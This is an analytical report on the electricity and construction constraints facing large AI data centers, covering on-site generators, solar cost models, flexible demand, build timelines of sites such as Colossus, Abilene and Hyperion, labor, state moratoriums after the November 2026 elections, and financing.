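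Turbine makers also can't immediately produce more blades, even with more money. The blades have to survive extreme heat, so manufacturers grow each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) identifies the blades and the ceramic cores as the scarcest parts. Some of the alloys contain yttrium, a metal whose export China restricts.

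### Smaller generators

Companies that can't get a large turbine are buying many small generators and installing them beside their data centers. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. The table compares the main types of generator. Its figures come from Pandey and colleagues, except those for large turbines.

| Generator | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Installation |
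|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbine | Hundreds of MW | About $1,500 | 3–7 years | About 2 years |
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks |
| Medium-speed piston engine | 7–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months |
| High-speed piston engine | 3–5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Can be a few weeks |

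The prices date from December 2025 and were rising, but most small generators cost much less than the $3,500 in the calculation above. They cost more to fuel because they are less efficient than a combined-cycle plant. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that AI companies would accept 30 percent lower efficiency to get power sooner. They would then burn about 43 percent more gas per kilowatt-hour (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43) and emit correspondingly more carbon dioxide.

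xAI avoided even the shorter waits by renting. For Colossus, its data center in Memphis, it leased 16 MW turbines that fit on ordinary trucks and added 34 truck-mounted piston engines. This was one reason it could open the site within months. Renting works only while someone has spare generators, and many companies now want them.

Piston engines resemble car engines but can be as long as a bus. They run at lower temperatures than turbines, so manufacturers can make most of the parts from ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. They also cope better with dust and hot weather. Their drawback is that a large plant needs many of them. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant would need 500 engines of 5 MW each, including spares. If each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, technicians would have to do about 2,200 services a year, or six a day.

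OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each and would soon start operating, Holbrook and colleagues reported in September 2026. The engines add up to at least 2.1 GW, roughly the facility power that Epoch AI estimates for the site. Less than a year earlier, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reported that no planned AI data center had more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.

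Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Crews can install them in weeks, and they emit less air pollution than engines or turbines. Bloom Energy is the main supplier. Dylan Patel says that its fuel cells cost somewhat more than a combined-cycle plant but that the company can expand production quickly. Google plans to use 900 MW of them in Wyoming, alongside more than a gigawatt of large Mitsubishi turbines.

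Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generation at AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. If other sites need as much generation as Shackelford County, roughly 1.5 GW for each gigawatt of IT power, these orders could supply about 50 GW of computing. Patel forecasts that companies worldwide will add the same amount in total in 2027. But by the end of 2026, on-site plants will power only about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States. The orders show that companies are willing to pay, but the plants still have to clear several obstacles before they produce power.

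### Air pollution, permits and other delays

In 2025, University of Tennessee researchers analyzed air quality around Colossus for *TIME* magazine. According to Ostrovsky, they found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed its gas turbines. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as traffic or weather, but gas turbines are known to emit nitrogen dioxide.

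American air permits depend on how much a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year. Above 250 tons of any one pollutant, most gas plants face a full federal review, with computer modeling of air quality and a public comment period. The limit is the same for plants of any size, so a gigawatt plant would have to be a hundred times as clean per kilowatt-hour as a 10 MW plant to stay below it. The Clean Air Act requires a decision within a year of a complete application, and Pandey and colleagues report that a permit can take a year or more even in Texas.

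xAI found a way around some of this delay for its second Memphis site, Colossus 2. The data center is in Tennessee, but the company put the power plant a short distance away in Mississippi. The state let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit. In March 2026 it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. xAI saved this time by choosing a more permissive state, and another company would save it only where regulators allowed the same thing.

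Permits have also delayed other projects. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a 1.3 GW site for OpenAI in New Mexico, and a Nebius site in New Jersey both switched to fuel cells after permitting problems. The buyers solved the permit problem by paying more for cleaner machines. But fuel cells still need gas, and Project Jupiter's pipeline was late too. Some suppliers truck in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready, but this becomes harder as a site grows.

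Labor is a further constraint. Dylan Patel expects the shortage of electricians to double or triple their wages, but training new ones takes years.

Smaller developers also have trouble raising the money. Lenders want to see a long-term contract with a customer, and the customer wants a believable schedule. The developer can't offer that schedule without paying deposits on equipment, and it needs the loan to pay them. A company as rich as Google can pay the deposits itself.

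Paying a utility often buys less certainty about when power will arrive than paying for on-site power. According to SemiAnalysis, developers who want grid power now often have to post large guarantees or promise to pay for new power plants, yet many utilities face no penalty if the connection is late. Contracts for on-site power more often include penalties for delay.

Many companies plan to use both on-site generation and the grid. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes a typical sequence. On-site gas generators and batteries supply the first buildings after about 24 months. The owner installs the main grid transformer by about month 36, and grid power arrives between months 48 and 60. Some of the generators then stay as backup. The paper's simulations suggest that batteries can keep the voltage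 steady while the gas generators supply most of the energy, which matters because a site without a grid connection has to absorb its own power swings.

### Solar, batteries and nuclear power

A solar farm needs no turbine or pipeline and produces no air pollution while it runs, but it takes a lot of land. Panels produce only 15 to 25 percent of their rated power on average, so Dwarkesh Patel and Dean estimate that a 1 GW data center needs 4 to 7 GW of them, plus batteries for the night. They estimate that this would take 30,000 workers and about 20,000 acres. Panels that don't turn to follow the sun might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers, because crews can pack them closer together and install them faster. The buyer would need more panels, but panels are cheap.

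New nuclear plants take little land and cost little to run, but they take too long to build for a company that wants power this decade. Companies have instead bought power from existing or retired reactors, but there are only a few of those. Pandey and colleagues don't expect on-site nuclear or geothermal plants to add much new power over the next three years.

### A cost comparison across the United States

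The most detailed comparison of these options came out in November 2026. Newkirk and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley, modeled an AI data center at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Their standard site has 100,000 H100 GPUs and a peak demand of about 131 MW. At each location they compared four sources of power:

- Solar panels and batteries that supply the site with alternating current (AC).
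- Solar panels and batteries that supply it with direct current (DC).
- An off-grid plant with gas turbines and diesel backup.
- A grid connection.

The model calculates the site's demand for every hour of a typical year, including the extra cooling on hot days. For the off-grid options, a program searches for the cheapest design that can meet the full demand for at least 99 percent of the year. Costs are in 2022 dollars, with a discount rate of 7 percent. The panels last 25 years, and the owner replaces the batteries once, after 13 years.

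The DC design was on average 18 percent, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, cheaper than the AC one. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and chips use it, so the DC site needs no inverters and loses less energy in conversion. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, DC power cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and AC power 33 cents, a difference worth $570 million over the life of the site.

The cost of solar power depended heavily on the longest cloudy spell. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California received about the same sunlight over the year, but power cost 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in California, because the California site needed enough panels and batteries to get through a much cloudier five-day stretch. The cost of gas power depended more on plant size. In eastern Colorado, power from gas plants of 10 to 20 MW cost 25 to 30 cents, and larger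 plants cut that by as much as 15 cents. Gas became as cheap as DC solar at about 30 MW.

By these figures alone, the grid usually wins. Industrial power costs 5.5 cents in Houston, for example. Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The formula discounts both costs and electricity to present value. It values each lost GPU-hour at $2.40, the market rent for an H100. Solar takes two years to build, gas about four years and a grid connection 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. The researchers also tested a case in which gas takes three years. The table shows the share of locations where each option had the lowest speed-adjusted cost.

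| Option | Gas takes four years | Gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Grid | About 15% | 9.2% |
| Gas turbines | Almost none | 35.2% |

By a rough calculation, a year's delay costs 100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.40 per GPU-hour, or about $2.1 billion. The site uses about 0.9 TWh a year, so paying 27 cents per kWh instead of 5.5 adds roughly $190 million a year, or about $2.3 billion in present value over 25 years at 7 percent. Solar at 27 cents therefore beats very cheap grid power if it comes online a little over a year sooner. In East Texas, where the grid takes about three years and power costs less than 6 cents, the grid is the better choice in the model.

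Whether solar beats the grid depends on what a GPU-hour is worth. At the median location, it must be worth more than $1.61. The $2.40 figure is rent, and subtracting the $1.40 an hour that an H100 costs to own and run leaves a profit of $1.00. A company that could delay buying its chips should use a value close to $1.00, and would then choose the grid at more than half of the locations. However, newer chips do more valuable work with each kilowatt-hour, which makes getting power sooner worth more.

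The study also leaves out piston engines, fuel cells and rented generators, the equipment that companies are buying most eagerly. Its gas plants all use new turbines. If a buyer can get engines in 15 to 24 months and install them quickly, solar loses much of its speed advantage. The study makes a good case for avoiding a long wait, but it doesn't show that solar is the best way to do that.

Other assumptions could shift the results in either direction. Newkirk and colleagues used grid connection waits for power plants rather than data centers. They left out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is. They also assumed that a company can get land for a solar farm without delay and can buy the DC equipment it needs, some of which isn't yet on sale. Designing for a typical year of weather made solar look about 4.5 percent too cheap. The 85 percent is a share of locations,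 many far from any planned data center.

### Cutting demand at the grid's peak

A company may be able to get grid power sooner if it agrees to use less at certain hours. The imaginary grid described earlier fell 2 GW short on the hottest afternoons after a 5 GW data center connected. If the data center cut its draw by 40 percent during those hours, the existing power plants would be enough.

In 2025 Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year (0.0025 × 8,760), or cutting power by a quarter for about 88 hours.

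The data center would lose only a quarter of a percent of its rent, or $25 million to $33 million of the $10 billion to $13 billion that each gigawatt earns in a year. Waiting an extra year for a connection would lose the full year's rent. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that AI is unusually well suited to flexible demand because operators can pause or move AI training and inference more easily than most other data center work. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Out of Thin Air* recommends flexible demand as a quick source of capacity while turbines and transformers are scarce.

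There is some evidence that data centers can draw less from the grid when demand peaks. Ghosh and colleagues describe a trial in which a large cloud facility cut its power use by 25 percent for three hours and still provided the service it had promised customers. According to Epoch AI, Colossus runs on grid power at ordinary times and on its own generators during peaks. That protects the grid without stopping the GPUs, but the generators add to local air pollution on hot afternoons. Batteries could do the same without the pollution, though they usually run out after a few hours, and a heat wave can last for days.

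To get from a three-hour trial to 76 GW, grid operators would have to trust hundreds of sites to cut their demand on the same hot afternoons, year after year. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that no framework rewards large customers for cutting demand when electricity is short, although power producers already have incentives to cut output when there is too much. PJM's proposed faster service for flexible customers would partly fill that gap if FERC approves it.

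The national total is also a poor guide to any one site, because cutting demand for 22 hours doesn't help where the local lines are full for much of the year. If companies add capacity as fast as Dylan Patel forecasts and put 70 percent of it in the United States, new sites will use up the 76 GW by early 2028. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean likewise think it would cover only the growth from 2026 to 2028 if AI grows very quickly.

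### Taking the computing to the power

Few places can supply 10 GW to a single data center, but many have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Epoch AI worked out how a company could train one model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of optical fiber would connect them.

The sites would use the synchronous training described earlier, with each site in the place of a group of chips. Epoch AI assumed an enormous model with 72 trillion weights, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days:

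- Each step processes 1.1 billion tokens, so training takes about 1.8 million steps.
- 100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step.
- Sending 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each at 6 million gigabits a second takes about 0.19 seconds.
- The signal needs another 0.02 seconds or so to travel around the ring.

The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5 percent of each step. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, training would take at most five days longer. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. Companies have already tried this on a smaller scale. Nvidia, for example, trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

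The network looks affordable, but the power may be harder to get. The site with the most spare capacity, the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of what it could over a year because it runs mainly when demand peaks. A data center beside it would compete for its power at those times and would have to cut its demand, so the other 22 sites would have to wait for it or take over its share of the work. Epoch AI acknowledges that these plants may not be available and uses them only to show that such capacity exists.

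Splitting a run across states also means more permits, more crews and more connections that can fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split training mainly above 10 GW. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a simpler way to split a 10 GW run, across ten sites of about a gigawatt each. Each would still be one of the largest data centers operating today.

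Elon Musk wants to put GPUs in orbit, where solar power is almost free and a company doesn't need local permits for a power plant. Dylan Patel doesn't expect this to happen on a large scale this decade. Free power would save little, and launching the chips would delay their use by months. Technicians couldn't easily replace the many GPUs that fail early, and the satellites would need expensive lasers to exchange data. They would also need the same scarce chips as data centers on the ground.

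## How long large sites take to build, and what delays them

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, turned an empty factory in Memphis into a working AI data center in about four months. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will probably need four years to run its first chips. The table compares these two with five other large sites. The start is the first visible work on the land, and first power is when the first part of the site went into service. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power as of late November 2026.

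| Site | Start | First power | Months between | IT power now | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 | 340 MW | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
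| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | 636 MW | 636 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | 369 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Meta Hyperion | December 2024 | End of 2028 (forecast) | 48 | 0 | 2,064 MW (2029) |

Whether a site already had a building and a supply of power explains these differences better than its chips do. Colossus 2, Abilene and both Fairwater sites run Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, yet they took between 8 and 33 months to start.

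xAI built Colossus 1 in an existing building, a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at the site, and 100,000 H100s were running by September 2, 131 days later. xAI's well-known figure of 122 days is therefore about right, but it doesn't include putting up a building. The hurry also led to some rework. In 2025 xAI replaced the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and for about two months usable IT power was down from 340 MW to 268 MW.

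Colossus 2 also began beside an existing building. By September 2025, a little over six months after land clearing, crews had installed 121 chillers and connected a battery facility, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The first 110,000 GPUs were running in October, on power from xAI's own gas turbines in Mississippi.

Abilene started on bare land, but it already had a 200 MW substation from 2022. That was enough for the first two buildings, so the opening date depended on construction rather than grid power. The first building took 16 months. The other seven followed within about 13 months, adding roughly 55 MW of IT power a month, because crews worked on several at once.

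At Hyperion, by contrast, buildings were finished long before power is due to arrive. Satellite images from September 2026 show three complete buildings, 21 months after land clearing began, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists no running chips in any of them. Epoch AI expects first power at the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy plans to finish two gas plants with a total of 1,508 MW beside the campus. The three buildings would by then have been complete for 27 months. Meta has agreed to finance seven gas plants in addition to three already planned, for a total of 7.5 GW, according to Fortune (2026). That would increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30 percent.

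(The 2028 date may be too late. Meta would have little reason to install cooling equipment two years before it needed any, and Entergy might be able to supply some power from its existing plants.)

### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images that show land clearing or from a local permit that records it. Free low-resolution images are available about every three days if the weather is clear. Sharper images, which show individual fans and generators, are available less often.

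The start of operations is harder to date because it happens indoors. Epoch AI looks for a finished building with cooling and power equipment, and checks this evidence against permits and company statements. Without better evidence, it assumes a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete. Crews use that time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there after 150 days, the analysts don't count the building as open until they see it.

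Analysts also use smaller clues, such as parked cars. In March 2026, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete from above, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI therefore guessed that the third and fourth weren't fully running. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was operational, which matched the capacity of two buildings.

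The 150-day rule can be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the last two buildings to open at New Carlisle probably took about nine months from roof to operation. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the analysts have to estimate their power from permits, chip counts and third-party reports rather than from fans and chillers.

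Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first took the equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat.

Epoch AI often dates a later building by assuming that it took as long as an earlier one. The resulting dates are reasonable estimates, but they can't show whether crews get faster with practice. Epoch AI chose the opening date for Abilene's third and fourth buildings partly because it gave them the same 16 months as the first building. It expects New Carlisle's next 14 buildings to take the same 22 months from foundations to operation as the first 16.

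The estimates also change in jumps. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 at 946 MW on November 6 and at 1,246 MW by the end of the month. Some of the additional 300 MW was probably there earlier, because crews are unlikely to have added that much in three weeks.

Build times taken from company announcements can also be unreliable. Amazon says construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Satellite images show land clearing seven months before Amazon's start date, and Epoch AI puts the opening about two months later than Amazon does. The seven buildings therefore took 7 months by Amazon's dates, or about 16 months from land clearing to Epoch AI's opening date.

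Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but it had only about 350 MW of cooling at the time, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. In June, Microsoft called Fairwater Wisconsin "fully operational" and ahead of schedule, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists only one of the eleven planned buildings as running, so Microsoft was presumably describing only the first phase.

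Outside researchers have found the same kind of mismatch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of Colossus and a site in the United Arab Emirates, and finds inconsistencies at both. Epoch AI's dates are rough, but it applies one definition to every site, which makes its dates better for comparing companies.

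### Did the gigawatt sites arrive in 2026?

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five data centers would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The table compares those predictions with Epoch AI's later estimates, which are converted from IT power using its usual overhead ratios.

| Site | Predicted month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | Passed 1 GW around March |
| Colossus 2 | February | Passed 1 GW around June |
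| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | About 0.8 GW, with no further growth forecast |
| Meta Prometheus (Ohio) | May | About 0.8 GW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July | Probably passed 1 GW around November |

Three of the five sites have probably reached a gigawatt, two to four months late. Abilene is the least certain of the three. At 147 MW of facility power per building, it needs seven buildings to pass a gigawatt, and Oracle had delivered six by September 10. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, but Oracle gave no date for them.

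Atlanta's miss may reflect the size of the campus as much as the speed of construction. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes two more buildings under construction there, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

The forecast for the computing power of the largest site, Colossus 2, was more accurate. Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site now has almost 1.5 million.

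Projected dates further in the future have moved more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for the Wisconsin site by late 2027. The current forecast is about 2.7 GW of facility power in May 2028. Microsoft has also changed the design, and in May 2026 crews were regrading land for nine new buildings that replace the original layout. Hyperion's first phase has slipped from January to December 2028.

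Even forecasts made a few months ahead were often too early. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have about a million H100-equivalents by October, but it had 770,000 in late November, hardly more than in May. Epoch also expected a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 990,000 by mid-November, which would have made it the third-largest site in the world, but it wasn't in the top five. QTS had finished the steel frame there in five months, so a site can evidently be delayed even after its frame goes up quickly.

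Epoch AI tries to give the earliest likely date for each milestone, so sites should reach milestones after the forecast date more often than before it. A middle estimate would be at least three or four months later than Epoch AI's date for a milestone forecast within the next year, and probably later still for one forecast for 2028.

### Which steps a repeated design shortens

A builder can work on the building, the power supply and the chip order at the same time. The last one to finish sets the opening date:

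opening date = latest of (building ready, power ready, chips delivered) + installation and testing

A standard design mostly shortens the building work and the installation. The next table goes through the main steps.

| Step | Does repeating the hardware shorten it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying land | No | Hyperion's campus grew from 2,250 acres to about 3,650 |
| Design | Yes, while the design stays the same | Microsoft redrew its second area in Wisconsin |
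| Permits | A little, since officials know the design | Texas stopped issuing some permits altogether in September 2026 |
| Grid works and power plants | No | Abilene's 1 GW substation looked complete in July 2026, 26 months after land clearing |
| Purchasing | Yes, if the company orders in bulk and early | Large transformers and switchgear can still take 18 months |
| Building shell | Partly, through factory-made parts | Crews still have to grade the land and pour foundations |
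| Fitting out the halls | Yes | Factory-assembled power equipment cuts it from 5.5 months to 2.5, by Bontigui and colleagues' estimate |
| Installing racks | Yes | Abilene's first 50,000 GPUs took about three months |
| Starting up a new chip generation | No | Some cloud providers take six months |

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that fully modular building cuts construction time by 36 percent. Abilene received its first racks 13 months after land clearing. A 36 percent cut would have brought that forward by almost five months, and the first building could have opened that much sooner. The real saving would be smaller because Abilene already used many factory-made parts. At Hyperion, the same cut would have finished the first three buildings in month 13 instead of month 21, but they would still wait for power until month 48.

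Repeating a design helps least at the end of the process if the chips are new, because they have to be debugged. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean estimate that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, not counting time to debug a new generation of chips. A company can skip most of the debugging by installing racks it already knows, but it gets older chips.

Some evidence suggests that construction itself is getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) monitored 138 American projects weekly by satellite and found that build times had shortened by five months. SynMax sells this data, and the sample includes only projects that have broken ground, so it leaves out sites still waiting for a permit or a grid connection. The projects are also much smaller than the ones above, averaging about 65 MW.

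### How many workers it takes

Patel and Dean think skilled labor might become the worst shortage. At Abilene's ratio of 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW, building 100 GW would take 417,000 workers. They call this calculation naive and expect builders to become more efficient.

The bigger problem is that it assumes all 100 GW is under construction at once. If companies spread the work over five years and each site takes two, crews can finish one site and go on to the next:

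- 100 GW ÷ 5 years = 20 GW finished each year.
- 20 GW a year × 2 years per site = 40 GW under construction at any time.
- 40 GW × 4,170 workers per gigawatt ≈ 167,000 workers.

That is about 2 percent of America's eight million construction workers. The strain on electricians would be greater. If they make up 30 to 40 percent of the projects' workforce, the projects would need 50,000 to 67,000 of them, or 6 to 8 percent of the country's electricians.

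But the number of workers depends on how fast companies build, and 20 GW a year may be too low an estimate. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the United States alone will add 62 GW of data centers in 2028. If each project takes two years, keeping up that pace would mean having 124 GW under construction at once. That would require about 520,000 workers, more than Patel and Dean's original figure, including around a fifth to a quarter of all American electricians.

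Neither number allows for factory-made parts, which reduce the work on site. On the other hand, Abilene's workforce was nearly twice as large at its peak, and an electrician in Ohio may not want to move to West Texas for a year. Patel and Dean expect high pay to draw enough people from other construction work for the next few years. But Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that a lack of skilled workers and equipment already threatens even prominent projects backed by big technology companies.

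### Local opposition and moratoriums

Seven in ten Americans oppose building a data center in their community, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. Politicians have responded, and PBS reported in September 2026 that governors who used to compete for data centers are now tightening the rules. Some have stopped sales tax exemptions for new projects. Other states want data centers to pay for their own electricity supply, use less water, disclose more about their operations and win local support before they get a permit.

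In April 2026 the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued xAI, alleging that it was running the turbines that power Colossus 2 without permits. The groups believed there were 33 turbines, but Mississippi's environmental regulator confirmed 46, and the research firm Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The site has kept growing since then, but a ruling against xAI could still disrupt it.

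By the fall of 2026, local bans and pauses had delayed very little data center capacity. Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in September that about 20 GW of projects were in places with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 GW faced a delay. Most of the other projects were legally protected or wouldn't need the affected approval until the pause ended. Bans also often apply only to later projects. For example, Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, while a site for OpenAI's Stargate program is under construction there.

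State governments can do much more to delay construction. Texas, the largest American data center market, began an audit of its queue for grid connections on August 3, 2026. On September 21 it also froze data center permits from its environmental agency, which can also delay on-site gas plants because they need air permits. In October, Oregon extended its own freeze, which runs until July 2027, to air and water-discharge permits.

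### The November 2026 elections

The midterm elections on November 3 made longer pauses more likely. In nine states with 158.6 GW of planned capacity, the current or incoming governor has ordered a pause or pledged to order one, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). Another 69.2 GW is planned in states whose winning candidates want new rules but no pause.

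*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the energy analytics firm Orennia counts 191 GW as newly at risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The two firms probably use different lists of projects and definitions of risk, but the same three states account for 130 of the 159 GW in Thomas's figures.

Both totals overstate the threat. If 158.6 GW is 41 percent of planned US capacity, the full amount is about 387 GW, which would take more than six years to build even at the 62 GW a year that SemiAnalysis expects for 2028. Many of these projects would never open, whoever is governor. Martucci reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online.

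Thomas counts 56.7 GW under construction nationwide and considers it less exposed to the pledges, which are about new construction. Barkin and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states in 2027 is already under construction. Most of the capacity due in 2028 is not yet under construction. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that if every candidate who wanted a pause won, the affected states would contain about 30 GW of the capacity planned for 2028.

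Texas matters most, with close to 30 percent of the 2028 total, or about 18 GW. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. Republicans still control the state senate, so the two sides will have to agree on a law. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027. The freeze will have run for about eight months if it lasts until the end of the session, and almost a year if it lasts until new laws take effect in late summer.

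An eight-month delay to every Texas project would push about 12 GW from 2028 into 2029 (8/12 of 18 GW, if openings are spread evenly over the year). That is about a fifth of the growth SemiAnalysis expects nationally. The actual figure should be lower, since some projects already have their permits. Governor Greg Abbott, who ordered the freeze, could also restart permits before he leaves office in January, since the grid operator plans to file its audit on December 10.

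The Ohio and Georgia pledges are less definite. Amy Acton in Ohio wants a pause until data centers meet conditions that include using union labor and supplying their own energy, but she hasn't said whether she would order the pause herself. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia wants to pause all new construction. Democrats won a majority on the commission that sets the terms on which Georgia Power serves data centers.

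### How the industry has replied

James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, says speculative developers had inflated connection queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). On this view, stricter rules mainly remove projects that nobody was going to build. Vistra sells electricity and would benefit from confidence in future demand, but his claim about inflated queues fits utilities' long-standing complaints about duplicate requests.

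Other companies are offering concessions. Developers have proposed credits toward household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to drop the nondisclosure agreements that kept residents from knowing who was behind a project. Meta says it has given more than $1.6 billion of work at Hyperion to local companies and expects about 1,000 permanent jobs there. According to Baxtel, Meta also estimates that its agreement with Entergy could save Louisiana customers $2 billion over 20 years.

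These offers cost little compared with a delay. Meta's estimate comes to $100 million a year, at a site that Epoch AI expects to cost $78 billion. So Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions than about pauses. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling design and keep building, but it can't spend its way out of a pause if the state has stopped issuing the permit.

### Paying for the sites

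Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle paid for most of their early AI construction with cash from their businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would exceed that cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than their cash flow have to use savings, borrow, sell shares or find partners.

Meta shares the cost of its Hyperion data center with the investment firm Blue Owl. Blue Owl owns 80 percent of a $27 billion joint venture that pays for the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, and Meta owns the other 20 percent, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture. The total is close to what Epoch AI's cost model predicts for everything except the servers, which is $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power,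 or about $25 billion for 2.06 GW. In the same model, the servers would cost about another $54 billion. Meta still has to pay for the servers, which age faster than the rest of the site.

People who follow the industry disagree about whether money is the main limit. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck in the buildout. All three companies rent out GPUs and have to raise money for the hardware before customers pay to use it. The article also cites a McKinsey projection that data center demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, at a cost of almost $7 trillion.

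By contrast, Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concludes from a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be what stops growth in the near future. Hutcheson acknowledges that the largest AI companies plan infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise themselves.

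Part of the reason is that an AI company can use a data center without buying it. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, and Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the two sites at $52 billion, which Anthropic didn't have to raise in advance. The owners take on the financial risk instead, since they would be left with the chips if their tenant's revenue fell. Anthropic is also one of the most successful AI companies, so the study is better evidence about the strongest borrowers than about weaker ones.

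If a customer pulls out of a large site with power, another company can take its place. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, and by June 2026 Epoch AI listed Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user. The expansion should open in the fall of 2027.
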